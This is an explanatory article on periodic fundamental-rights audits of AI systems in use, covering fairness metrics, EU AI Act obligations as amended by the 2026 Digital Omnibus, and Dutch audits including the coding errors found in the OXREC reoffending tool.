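# Periodic auditing of AI systems in use for breaches of fundamental rights

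## What a rights audit of an AI system in use is

A periodic rights audit is a structured check of an AI system that an organisation already uses, to find out whether it breaches anyone's fundamental rights. Constitutions, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights treaties guarantee these rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. The auditor checks the system against stated criteria, records a finding, and repeats the audit after an interval. Many AI systems are also examined before release, so the case for auditing depends on how a system that passed can go wrong later.

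Suppose a city buys software that scores people on housing benefit by how likely the city is to be overpaying them. When the software flags someone, the city freezes their payments until an investigator has read the file. Before selling the software, the developer tested it on old files and found that it flagged men and women at nearly the same rate. Two years after it went on sale, it flags 20 in every 100 women and 10 in every 100 men. No official intended this difference, and nobody at city hall notices it until one of the flagged women complains.

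### Five activities that are easy to confuse

People use the word "audit" for several things that the city, the company or an outsider might have done about this score. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing as a structured process for assessing an entity's past or present behaviour against relevant principles, regulations and norms. This definition covers checks both before and after release. A narrower one helps when dealing with rights in practice, because the different activities called audits rest on different evidence and support different conclusions.

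Conformity assessment comes before release. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name, usually carries out the assessment, but an outside body does so for some systems. The evidence is design documents, test results and quality control records. Under the EU's AI Act (defined terms in the European Commission's *Article 3*), the aim is to demonstrate whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and a pass shows only that it does. The company's trial on old files is part of this assessment. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, describes the Act's requirements as technical safeguards that support compliance with equality law but cannot ensure it.

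A fundamental rights impact assessment is a forecast by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (here, the city). The city writes it before first use, drawing on the provider's documentation and its own plans, and sets out who will act on a flag, who suffers if the flag is wrong, and how those people can complain. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a what-if analysis that starts from a general scenario and works down to particular uses. The assessment results in a list of risks and precautions, or a decision to drop the project. It cannot report the score's effects, because there are none yet. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that none of them assessed risks to fundamental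 rights in a structured way. The sample was small (38 interviews, a dozen of them with outside experts), and the AI Act's duty to assess these risks did not yet apply.

Monitoring is the continuous collection of data while the system runs, usually by the provider or the deployer. It draws on logs, error reports and counts of complaints, and can show that something has changed. A dashboard at city hall might have shown the flag rate for women rising month after month, but nobody would have been obliged to explain the rise. One deployer of an employment system told FRA that measuring bias by gender and age had raised awareness but had not led to any new process, measure or policy.

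A periodic audit must also reach a finding. An internal team or an independent auditor checks a defined period of the system's operation, such as the past year, against criteria fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the evidence that external auditors examine, which includes datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs, with interviews where needed. The audit can conclude whether the system met the criteria in that period, and the next audit can compare its result with this one. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit comes after deployment, correction can come late and some harm may already have spread. An audit after the city's first year might have caught the gap while it was small, but only after it had appeared.

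A complaint investigation starts with a person. The woman whose payments were frozen goes to a court, an ombudsman or an equality body (a public institution that helps victims of discrimination), and the investigator works outward from her file. Equality bodies are still developing the skills for this. The Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026) reports on a draft method, tested in Brussels that April, that helps caseworkers spot when a case may involve AI, investigate it and choose a remedy. A complaint can bring the woman redress, which an audit alone cannot. But the investigation begins only if she suspects something, and it may settle her case but not those of the other women the score flagged.

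### From a disparity to a breach

Whether the city has breached anyone's rights is a legal question, and lawyers answer it in steps. They look first for an interference, meaning any act that limits what the right protects. If the city reads a claimant's bank statements to compute her score, it interferes with her privacy even if the score comes out low. Most rights permit some interference (a few, such as the ban on torture, permit none). It becomes a breach if it fails any of four tests:

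- Legal basis: a law must allow the city to use these data in this way.
- Legitimate aim: recovering public money would qualify.
- Necessity: no less intrusive method would achieve the aim about as well.
- Proportionality: the gain must justify the burden on the people affected.

FRA includes the last two in the final step of its assessment method, and adds that the comparison should cover ways of reaching the same goal without AI. For the city, an obvious alternative is to check the same number of files at random.

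No one designed the score to treat women worse, so the relevant idea in discrimination law is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The standard guide, the FRA and Council of Europe *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018), has a chapter on statistics, available as LawEuro's *6.3. Role of statistics and other data*. It explains that figures are so useful because the rule looks harmless on its face, and the claimant has to show its effects on her group by comparison with others in a similar situation.

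If she manages that, she has raised a presumption of discrimination, and the burden of proof moves to the city, which holds the information she would need to prove the rest. According to the handbook's chapter on proof, available as LawEuro's *6.1. Shifting the burden of proof*, the city can either show that sex did not cause the difference in treatment or concede the connection and offer a reasonable and objective justification. If it can do neither, it is liable. As training slides from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2016) put it, "Presumption does not mean conclusion." The city can be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. ERA course material traces this to *Jenkins*, a 1981 judgment of the European Court of Justice on lower pay rates for part-time workers, where proof of an adverse effect was enough to make the employer justify it.

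So the gap of 20 to 10 does not prove a breach. The city might show that overpayments are more common among the women it pays, perhaps because more of them have earnings that vary from month to month, and that no gentler method finds as many overpayments. A court might or might not accept that. Equal rates would not rule out a breach either. The average for women could hide a large gap for single mothers, or the system could use data collected without a legal basis, which would wrong both sexes alike.

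Checking the list of inputs is even less conclusive. The deployer of a system that assesses prisoners' behaviour told FRA that two audits had found no bias in relation to the variables it used. If those audits examined only the variables, they could have missed what Xenidis calls proxy discrimination, where apparently neutral data reflect an inequality. For example, weekly working hours can be quite a good proxy for sex.

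All this limits what an auditor may write. FRA states that providers and deployers can assess risks, but only courts can decide whether a violation has occurred. The same applies to an auditor without judicial powers. In the city's case, a careful auditor would write that the figures are strong enough to raise a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, and that the city's records contain no justification. That finding is much more useful than "biased" or "fair", and a court could build on it.

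### Rights that do not show up in the numbers

For some rights there may be no disparity to measure. FRA interviewed two deployers of a system that helps asylum officials search for information about applicants' countries of origin. Both said that applicants are not told about it. One added that an appeal therefore cannot address the use of AI as such, only whether the officials overlooked relevant sources. This problem with the right to an effective remedy would remain even if the system treated all nationalities equally. An auditor finds it by reading the letters that applicants receive.

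To check privacy, an auditor also needs documents, such as the contract with the provider, the city's legal basis, and the rules on who may see the data and for how long. The case files matter most for checking whether claimants got a fair hearing. An auditor can pull fifty files and see whether the investigators wrote down their own reasons or copied the score, whether the claimant could answer before the money stopped, and how long a correction took. Interviews can reveal what people do not write down. FRA found that organisations rely heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, and it warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A procedure manual is unlikely to reveal this bias, but an interview might, for example if an investigator says that overriding a flag means an awkward talk with a supervisor.

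### Four measures on one table

Where numbers do help, it matters a great deal which ones the auditor picks. The table gives invented results for the city's score. "Overpaid" means a full check of the file found that the city had paid too much.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 800 |
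| Not flagged but overpaid | 45 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 90% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| Share overpaid among the flagged | 50% | 50% |
| Share overpaid among the rest | 5% | 5% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, which here means being left alone by the city. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women, it is 80/90, or 0.89. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so the score passes even though it flags women twice as often as men. This happens because the ratio compares the large groups that the city left alone, while the doubling is in the small groups that it flagged. When a system rarely imposes a burden, the ratio detects almost none of the disparity. If the score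 flagged 1% of men and 2% of women, the ratio would be 0.99.

The false positive rate is the share of people the city paid correctly whom the score still flags. The score flagged 50 of the 905 correctly paid men and 100 of the 860 correctly paid women. It fails on this measure because a correctly paid woman is about twice as likely as a correctly paid man to have her payments frozen.

The score also passes the test of calibration, which requires that the same score indicate the same likelihood of overpayment in each group. Half of the flagged men and half of the flagged women turn out to be overpaid, and among those not flagged the share is 5% for both. When these shares differ between groups, statisticians call it differential prediction.

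The conflict between these last two results is arithmetic and no amount of tuning will remove it. Write *f* for the share of a group that the score flags. With half the flags wrong, the wrongly flagged make up 0.5*f* of the group. The people whom the city paid correctly make up 0.5*f* + 0.95(1 − *f*), which comes to 0.95 − 0.45*f*. So the false positive rate is

0.5*f* / (0.95 − 0.45*f*)

and it rises with *f*. With *f* at 0.1 it gives the men's 5.5%, and at 0.2 the women's 11.6%. As long as a flag means the same for both sexes, is sometimes wrong, and overpayment is more common among women, more of the innocent women will get one. A deployer in the employment field told FRA that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories", and an organisation free to choose its measure after seeing the results will probably tell the kindest. This is why the criteria of an audit have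 to be on paper before the count begins.

The table also supports the city's best defence, which is that the score finds 50 overpayments in every 100 files, while random checks would find about 12 (235 among 2,000 claimants). That difference is directly relevant to necessity. Whether it justifies freezing the payments of 100 women who owe nothing is a question of proportionality, which would be much easier to answer if the city read the files before freezing any payments.

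Two cautions apply to any table of this kind. First, a real city would not know how many of the claimants the score did not flag had been overpaid, since nobody investigates them. It cannot work out a false positive rate unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged files. Second, the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the score is meant to find. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and since the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked the scores against costs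 alone could have missed this. The city should likewise check what "overpaid" measures, since it may lump fraud together with the city's own clerical errors.

### Why an approval goes out of date

The company's test showed almost no gap between men and women, and the company may have run it honestly. At least five things could have changed the gap since then.

The population may have changed since the system was introduced. If a large local employer moves its staff, most of them women, to irregular shifts, a score trained on steady wages may treat every higher-paid month as undeclared income. The use may also have changed. The city may have bought the score to decide who gets a reminder letter and only later used it to freeze payments, so an error that once led to an unnecessary letter can now leave someone without money for rent.

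The most obvious change is a new version. When the provider retrains the model or moves the threshold for a flag, the old test results describe a system that is no longer in use. Mökander and colleagues say that checking actual effects matters most for systems that keep learning after release. Retraining can also create a feedback loop. If investigators mostly open women's files, they will mostly find overpayments to women, and the next version will learn from those. Outsiders may struggle even to find out which version is running. Xenidis reports that when civil society groups in France asked for the family benefits agency's risk score, they got code from former models and a redacted list of variables.

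People's habits shift even when nobody changes the software. In the first months, the investigators read each file with some care. After a few thousand flags they may skim, so that a score meant as advice in effect determines the outcome.

The remaining possibility is a faulty installation. For example, the score may require monthly income while the city's database supplies weekly income for part-time workers. The city has then never run the system that the company tested, so nothing has drifted, and no examination before release could have shown the fault.

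Only the new version is clearly a change to the software. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to the AI system itself that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, so a different set of claimants or a tired team of investigators does not obviously count. One audit in the first few weeks would find the faulty installation, and once the city had repaired it there would be little reason to check for it again. Shifts in population and habit can begin the day after a clean audit, so audits have to be repeated to catch them.

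## The EU AI Act: approval before release and duties afterwards

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Several of those duties continue after release, which makes the Act relevant to periodic auditing. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of repeated audits under them or of what happens where audits are missing.

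Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain buys it and interviews only the top fifth. Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company has a provider's duties and the chain has a deployer's. Both must follow the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

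### The company approves its own tool

Before the first sale, the company has to carry out a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, the procedure for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III is internal control. The company checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and can lawfully put the ranking tool on the market without any outside body having examined it.

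An outside assessor, called a notified body, has a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition (point 1) and for AI in certain regulated products. A biometric provider can still choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) acts as the notified body. The ranking tool does not need an outside assessor even if no standards exist.

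Article 43 empowers the Commission to change this by requiring notified bodies to assess the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. It must first consider whether the notified bodies have the capacity and how well internal control protects fundamental rights. To judge that protection, it would need evidence of how self-approved systems affect people once they are in use.

Mökander and colleagues argued that the Commission's 2021 draft amounted to a Europe-wide auditing regime, with conformity assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. They also asked for stronger safeguards around internal checks. Calling the regime auditing fits their broad definition of the term, but the Act does not establish periodic audits, because the conformity assessment normally happens once and monitoring may never produce a finding.

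The company must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification" of the tool itself. Rebuilding it to rank current staff for promotion would probably count. But AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, these include any changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. If the company documents from the start that the tool will retrain every month on the supermarket recruiters' choices, the tool's rankings could shift for years without a new assessment, as long as the shift stays within what the company described.

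### What the company and the supermarket must watch

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the company to monitor the tool after selling it. The company must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the tool still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that providers should learn from experience and correct faults in time, and mentions the risks from systems that keep learning after they are sold.

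After release, the company checks the system against the same requirements as before. These include a search for biases in the training and test data. But the supermarket's interview lists could contain fewer and fewer women over fifty even if the data are in order and the system is as accurate as promised. The company might not notice, because it sees the rankings but not whom the supermarket interviewed and hired. Under Article 72 the relevant data "may" come from deployers, and the supermarket has to inform the company only "where relevant".

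The Omnibus also loosened the requirements for the plan. The Commission was to have prescribed a binding template, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. The European Parliament and Council explain that this will let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. That is reasonable for providers, but an auditor comparing two hiring tools may find that their makers recorded different things.

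The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This data requirement should cover faulty installations, such as an interface that drops part-time jobs from applicants' work histories.

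The supermarket must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the tool's provider largely decides what the supermarket looks for. If the instructions cover error messages but not interview rates by sex, a log of error messages may be enough. If the supermarket has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. But it is unlikely to have such a reason if it never compares the tool's results across groups of applicants.

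The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the tool to make or assist decisions about them, which helps them if they want to complain. The asylum applicants in FRA's interviews received no such notice.

### Six months of logs and a yearly audit

Article 26 also requires the supermarket to keep the logs that the tool generates automatically, if they are under its control, for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose and for at least six months. If the tool runs on the company's servers, Article 19 sets the same minimum for the company. Suppose the supermarket deletes each log after exactly six months, and an auditor arrives on 1 January to check the past year. The logs for January to June are already gone. If the auditor and the supermarket then spend a month agreeing on terms, July's logs are deleted too, and the auditor can check only five of the twelve months.

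In general, if the supermarket keeps logs for *R* months and the auditor copies them *D* months after the audited period ends, *R* − *D* months of that period survive. To cover a period of *T* months in full, the supermarket needs

*R* ≥ *T* + *D*

A yearly audit with a three-month delay needs logs that go back fifteen months. If logs are kept only for the legal minimum of six months and the delay is one month, the auditor would have to come every five months to leave no gap.

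Applications from the lost months may also differ from those that remain. Say 4,000 people apply in a year, 3,000 of them in spring, when the chain hires students for the summer. An auditor who copies the logs on 1 January can examine only the 1,000 applications from the second half of the year. If the tool marks down students with foreign school certificates, those logs will contain little evidence of it.

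Six months is the minimum for keeping logs, and there is a good argument for keeping a hiring tool's logs longer, since rejected applicants may bring claims and it takes time to see how the people hired turn out. But data protection law, which prevails over Article 26 where the two conflict, bars employers from keeping personal data longer than they need them. The supermarket could save monthly counts for each group before deleting the logs. This would protect applicants' privacy but limit what later auditors could examine. For example, if the counts by sex and by age are in separate tables, an auditor can't work out the result for older women.

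### Finding out who the applicants are

Logs may record how the tool ranked each person but not which group the person belongs to. EU law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, but organisations may process "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only under narrow exceptions. The 2024 Act made one such exception, which lets providers of high-risk systems use this data to look for bias. The Omnibus adds a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of these systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

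Under Article 4a, the supermarket may process data on applicants' ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), restrict access, and record why it needed the data. Article 4a already applies, well before the high-risk duties do, but it does not require deployers to look for bias.

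The European Parliament and Council argue that deployers as well as providers can cause bias, citing scoring tools that keep certain groups from getting public permits or services. Nine organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, object in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi). They fear that sensitive data will be routinely used in AI development, that advanced tools can identify people from coded data, and that systems outside the high-risk class will use the exception with little oversight. The last objection seems to me the strongest. For high-risk hiring tools, though, the legislators have the better case, because it is very hard to measure ethnic discrimination without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

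The conditions suit an internal check better than an independent audit. One of them bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data, and an outside auditor may well be another party. She could write the code, let the supermarket's staff run it on the supermarket's machines, and take away only the totals, but she has to trust that they ran it on the right files. Another condition requires the supermarket to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Next year's auditor can compare her totals with the old ones but may be unable to check how her predecessor calculated them.

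### An impact assessment that the supermarket does not owe

The Act's only duty to assess effects on fundamental rights as a whole is in Article 27. It applies to deployers that are public bodies or private organisations providing public services, and to those that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket is none of these, but a city hall that bought the same tool would have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. A private hospital ranking applicants for nursing posts probably would too, because Recital 96 mentions healthcare and education among the public services.

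The city must state how and how often it will use the tool, as well as the expected harm and the precautions, and send the results to the market surveillance authority before it starts. Once the tool is in use, the city must update this information if it "considers" that any of it has changed or gone out of date. The Act sets no interval for updates and does not require the city to measure anything before deciding whether one is needed. Even a conscientious update may therefore be just another forecast, made without counting whom the city interviewed.

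The Omnibus lets the city refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where that document already meets one of the obligations. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments really overlap, but it worries that deployers will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. It observes that most organisations focus on data security when they write one. The amended text requires that the obligation has already been met, so a cross-reference alone would not satisfy it. But someone at the authority would have to read both documents to notice that an obligation had not been met.

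### Incidents, rights bodies and compliant systems that do harm

In the 2024 text, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious damage to property, and an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool counts. If the supermarket identifies such an incident, it must immediately inform the company and then the authorities. The company must report it to the market surveillance authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of rights.

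The Commission had to issue guidance for providers on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

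I doubt that the reporting duty will give much early warning of discrimination. People notice a death, but a woman whom the tool ranks 300th out of 1,000 learns only that she did not get an interview. The infringement becomes visible when someone compares the groups and asks whether the employer can justify the difference. Even then, the company has to decide whether to call its own product unlawful before any court has done so. In cases like this, the duty is more likely to lead companies to report what an audit has found than to make the audit unnecessary.

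Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also start an inquiry. Article 77 lets them obtain any information or documentation that the Act requires, if they need it for their mandate. Since the Omnibus, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to provide access without undue delay and, if necessary, get the material from the company or the supermarket. The legislators present this as a clarification that reinforces cooperation, and add that the bodies keep any power to demand documents directly under other laws. EDRi expects the extra step to cause friction and delay, above all when police or migration authorities use the system. The effect will vary by country, because equality bodies without strong national powers to go directly to the supermarket will depend on how quickly and willingly the market surveillance authority acts.

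If documents are not enough to tell whether an infringement has occurred, Article 77(3) allows the rights body to make a reasoned request for testing. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test with the body closely involved. The Omnibus did not change Article 77(3). An equality body could ask for a hiring tool to be tested on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether it ranks them differently. This is the closest the Act comes to an independent check for discrimination. But the test happens only once the body suspects an infringement, and the authority does not have to repeat it. Testing the tool alone would also miss a recruiter who skips over certain names in the ranking.

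The Act also covers systems that meet every requirement but still do harm. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If it finds that the system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, Article 82 obliges it, after consulting the relevant rights body, to make the provider or deployer take appropriate measures. If an auditor found that the tool rejected qualified disabled applicants at twice the rate of others, the authority would have grounds to open an evaluation even if the company's conformity assessment and other paperwork were correct.

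### Does any article require a periodic rights audit?

No article appears to require an independent body to audit, at intervals, what a high-risk system does to people. The closest provision is in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, on the notified body's procedure. Once a notified body has approved a provider's quality management, it "shall carry out periodic audits" and give the provider a report.

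These audits are independent and recurring, although the annex sets no interval. They are meant to ensure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and documenting AI. The annex lets the notified body enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but gives it no right to enter the police station or border post where officers use them. The notified body "may" carry out additional tests on the systems it has certified, and could use them to look for different error rates between groups, but it could also meet its obligation by reviewing procedures alone. The ranking tool is not subject to these audits or tests because no notified body was involved in approving it.

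Although the Omnibus is a simplification law, it extended these audits to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended Article 43 applies the surveillance part of Annex VII to AI in these products, whereas the earlier text applied only the parts on technical documentation. The added audits still concern the manufacturer's quality management.

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the provider can extend it only after a reassessment. The reassessment tests again whether the system meets the Act's requirements and, like the first assessment, does not cover recruitment systems.

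Article 26 also requires deployers that use "post-remote" biometric identification, such as police searching recorded footage for a face, to report on that use every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. But deployers write these reports themselves, may leave out sensitive operational data, and may combine several deployments in one report.

Finally, the Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, to appoint independent external auditors. It supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model underneath, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the ranking tool's maker had built its own large language model and based the tool on it, the AI Office could send auditors to check the company, though it would not have to. (The yearly independent audits of very large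 platforms come from a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

| Provision | Who checks | When | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 72 | Provider | Throughout the system's life | Compliance with the Act's requirements |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | During use | Operation, following the provider's instructions |
| Article 26(10) | Deployer of post-remote biometric identification | Every year | Its own use of the system |
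| Article 27 | Public bodies and some others | Before first use, then when they consider it out of date | Expected effects on rights |
| Annex VII | Notified body | Periodically, with no set interval | The provider's quality management |
| Article 44 | Notified body | At least every four years for Annex III certificates | Compliance with the Act's requirements |
| Article 75a | External auditors | If the AI Office appoints them | Compliance with the Act |
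| Article 77(3) | Market surveillance authority, with a rights body | On a reasoned request | The system's behaviour in tests |
| Articles 79 and 82 | Market surveillance authority | When it has reason to suspect a risk | Compliance, and any remaining risk to rights |

The conclusion holds because no row in the table has all three of an independent checker, a fixed interval and a duty to examine effects on people. But the Act does not forbid such audits. A market surveillance authority could inspect a sample of hiring tools every year, and a notified body could make fairness tests a routine part of its visits. Whether they do will probably depend on their budgets.

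### Later dates and older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The provisions on monitoring by providers and on serious incidents are in practice delayed too. The date for their chapter did not move, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

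For auditors of hiring tools, the treatment of existing systems matters more than the delay. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The legislators explain that this rule covers the whole "type and model". Suppose the software company sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, and the supermarket buys an identical copy in 2029. As long as the design stays the same, the company needs no monitoring plan, and the Act does not oblige the supermarket to keep logs or to suspend the tool when it finds a risk. Both must still comply with equality and data protection law.

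An old tool could become discriminatory because new kinds of applicants apply or recruiters use it carelessly. These are two of the problems that periodic audits are best at catching, but neither changes the tool's design, so the tool could still never come under the high-risk rules. EDRi points out that companies have a reason to release products before the deadline. They may also have a reason to leave them unchanged afterwards, since retraining a tool to remove a known bias could be a significant change that brings in all the duties at once.

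Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A new tool that a city buys in 2028 must comply from the start, unless it is another copy of an older model.

The legislators justify the delay on the grounds that standards and national authorities arrived late, which made compliance costlier than expected. The standards were indeed late. The European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, announced the first one to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice dated 30 July, three days before the original deadline. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.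 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also lists problems with standards among the causes of the extension.

EDRi replies that better guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved the problem without amending the law, and that people at work, on benefits or in contact with the police will go unprotected for longer. Both sides can be right about the delay, but the exemption for older systems is harder to defend on the grounds that the standards are late. Late standards are a reason to give companies more time, but a company that first sold its system in 2027 could apply the standards in 2029 as easily as a newcomer. The 2030 date for public authorities shows that a final deadline was possible.

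A provider that follows EN 18286 can expect authorities to presume that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. Following it does not let a provider of biometric systems use the internal route, which depends on standards for the systems themselves. EN 18286 covers how an organisation is run, so it also does not specify how large a gap between groups a hiring tool may produce, or which measure should be used to detect it. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is the natural place for those rules, but it was still a draft at the end of July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC presented EN 18286 as the first standard published in support of the Act. Without an agreed standard on bias, the software company can choose the measure it uses to judge its own tool.

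## Dutch government algorithms: errors that went unchecked for years

Auditors can examine a system in use without waiting for the AI Act, and Dutch auditors began doing so several years ago. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how central government spends money and carries out policy, published a framework for auditing algorithms. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as who can change the code, and it includes ethical questions in all four areas.

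In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its audit framework to nine algorithms used by public bodies, and six did not meet the basic requirements. Those used by the police, the justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data each failed on several counts. The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The migration directorate and the identity office had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what, and the identity office could not verify for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly.

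The court's 2024 inventory covered more systems in less depth. Government organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only about one in twenty appeared in the public national algorithm register. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the register has included the justice ministry's high-risk AI systems and influential algorithms since the end of 2025. But an organisation can register an algorithm without testing it.

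### The score in every probation report

The nine algorithms did not include OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The service adopted it in 2018 and did not validate it again. Its errors were discovered in 2025, during the first investigation of algorithms by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). The case shows how errors can go undetected without repeated audits. The main source is the inspectorate's report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published on 12 February 2026.

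Probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on suspects and convicted offenders. They enter thirteen characteristics into OXREC, including age, sex, past violence, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The software estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years, both for any offence and for a violent one, and labels each risk low, medium or high. For the risk of any offence, "medium" means 30% to 50%. The probation service used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and includes the result in every advisory report. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

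Researchers at Oxford built the model in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Before adopting it, the service asked them to test it on 15,401 Dutch cases from 2011 and 2012. The model greatly overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developers lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor.

OXREC was also worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The usual measure is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random scores would give 0.5. OXREC achieved 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectorate classes as "limited".

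The test before release found a real problem, but it covered only the model, run on a research dataset. The officers would use software that the service had built into its own case system, and the service did not test that software well enough to notice that it calculated something different from the model.

### Reading the code

From January to October 2025 the inspectorate listed the service's seven algorithms and chose four for closer study: OXREC and three tools that predict reoffending by male sex offenders. Its staff read policy papers, scientific studies and privacy documents. They interviewed directors, privacy officials, IT staff, trainers and five probation officers, and consulted the data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They also compared OXREC's program code with the formulas that its developers had published, and found three defects.

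In the worst error, the software swapped OXREC's two formulas, applying the one for prisoners to everyone else and vice versa. Its estimates were therefore too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

The second defect was that the software counted prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because the two formulas were swapped, it applied the prisoners' formula to this group, so the two errors cancelled out for them.

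The third was a wrong number. In the calculation for any reoffending, the weight for drug misuse should have been 0.571 but was 0.512. OXREC is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how likely an event is over time. In such a model the weights for a person's characteristics add up to a score *s*, and the predicted chance of reoffending is

1 − *S*^exp(*s*)

where *S* is the chance that someone with a score of zero does not reoffend in the period. Lowering *s* by 0.059 cuts the exponent by about 6%. A drug user whose correct estimate was 40% would get about 38%, which is a small error unless the person is close to the boundary between two categories.

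The code, its version history and the design documents showed that all three defects dated from 2018.

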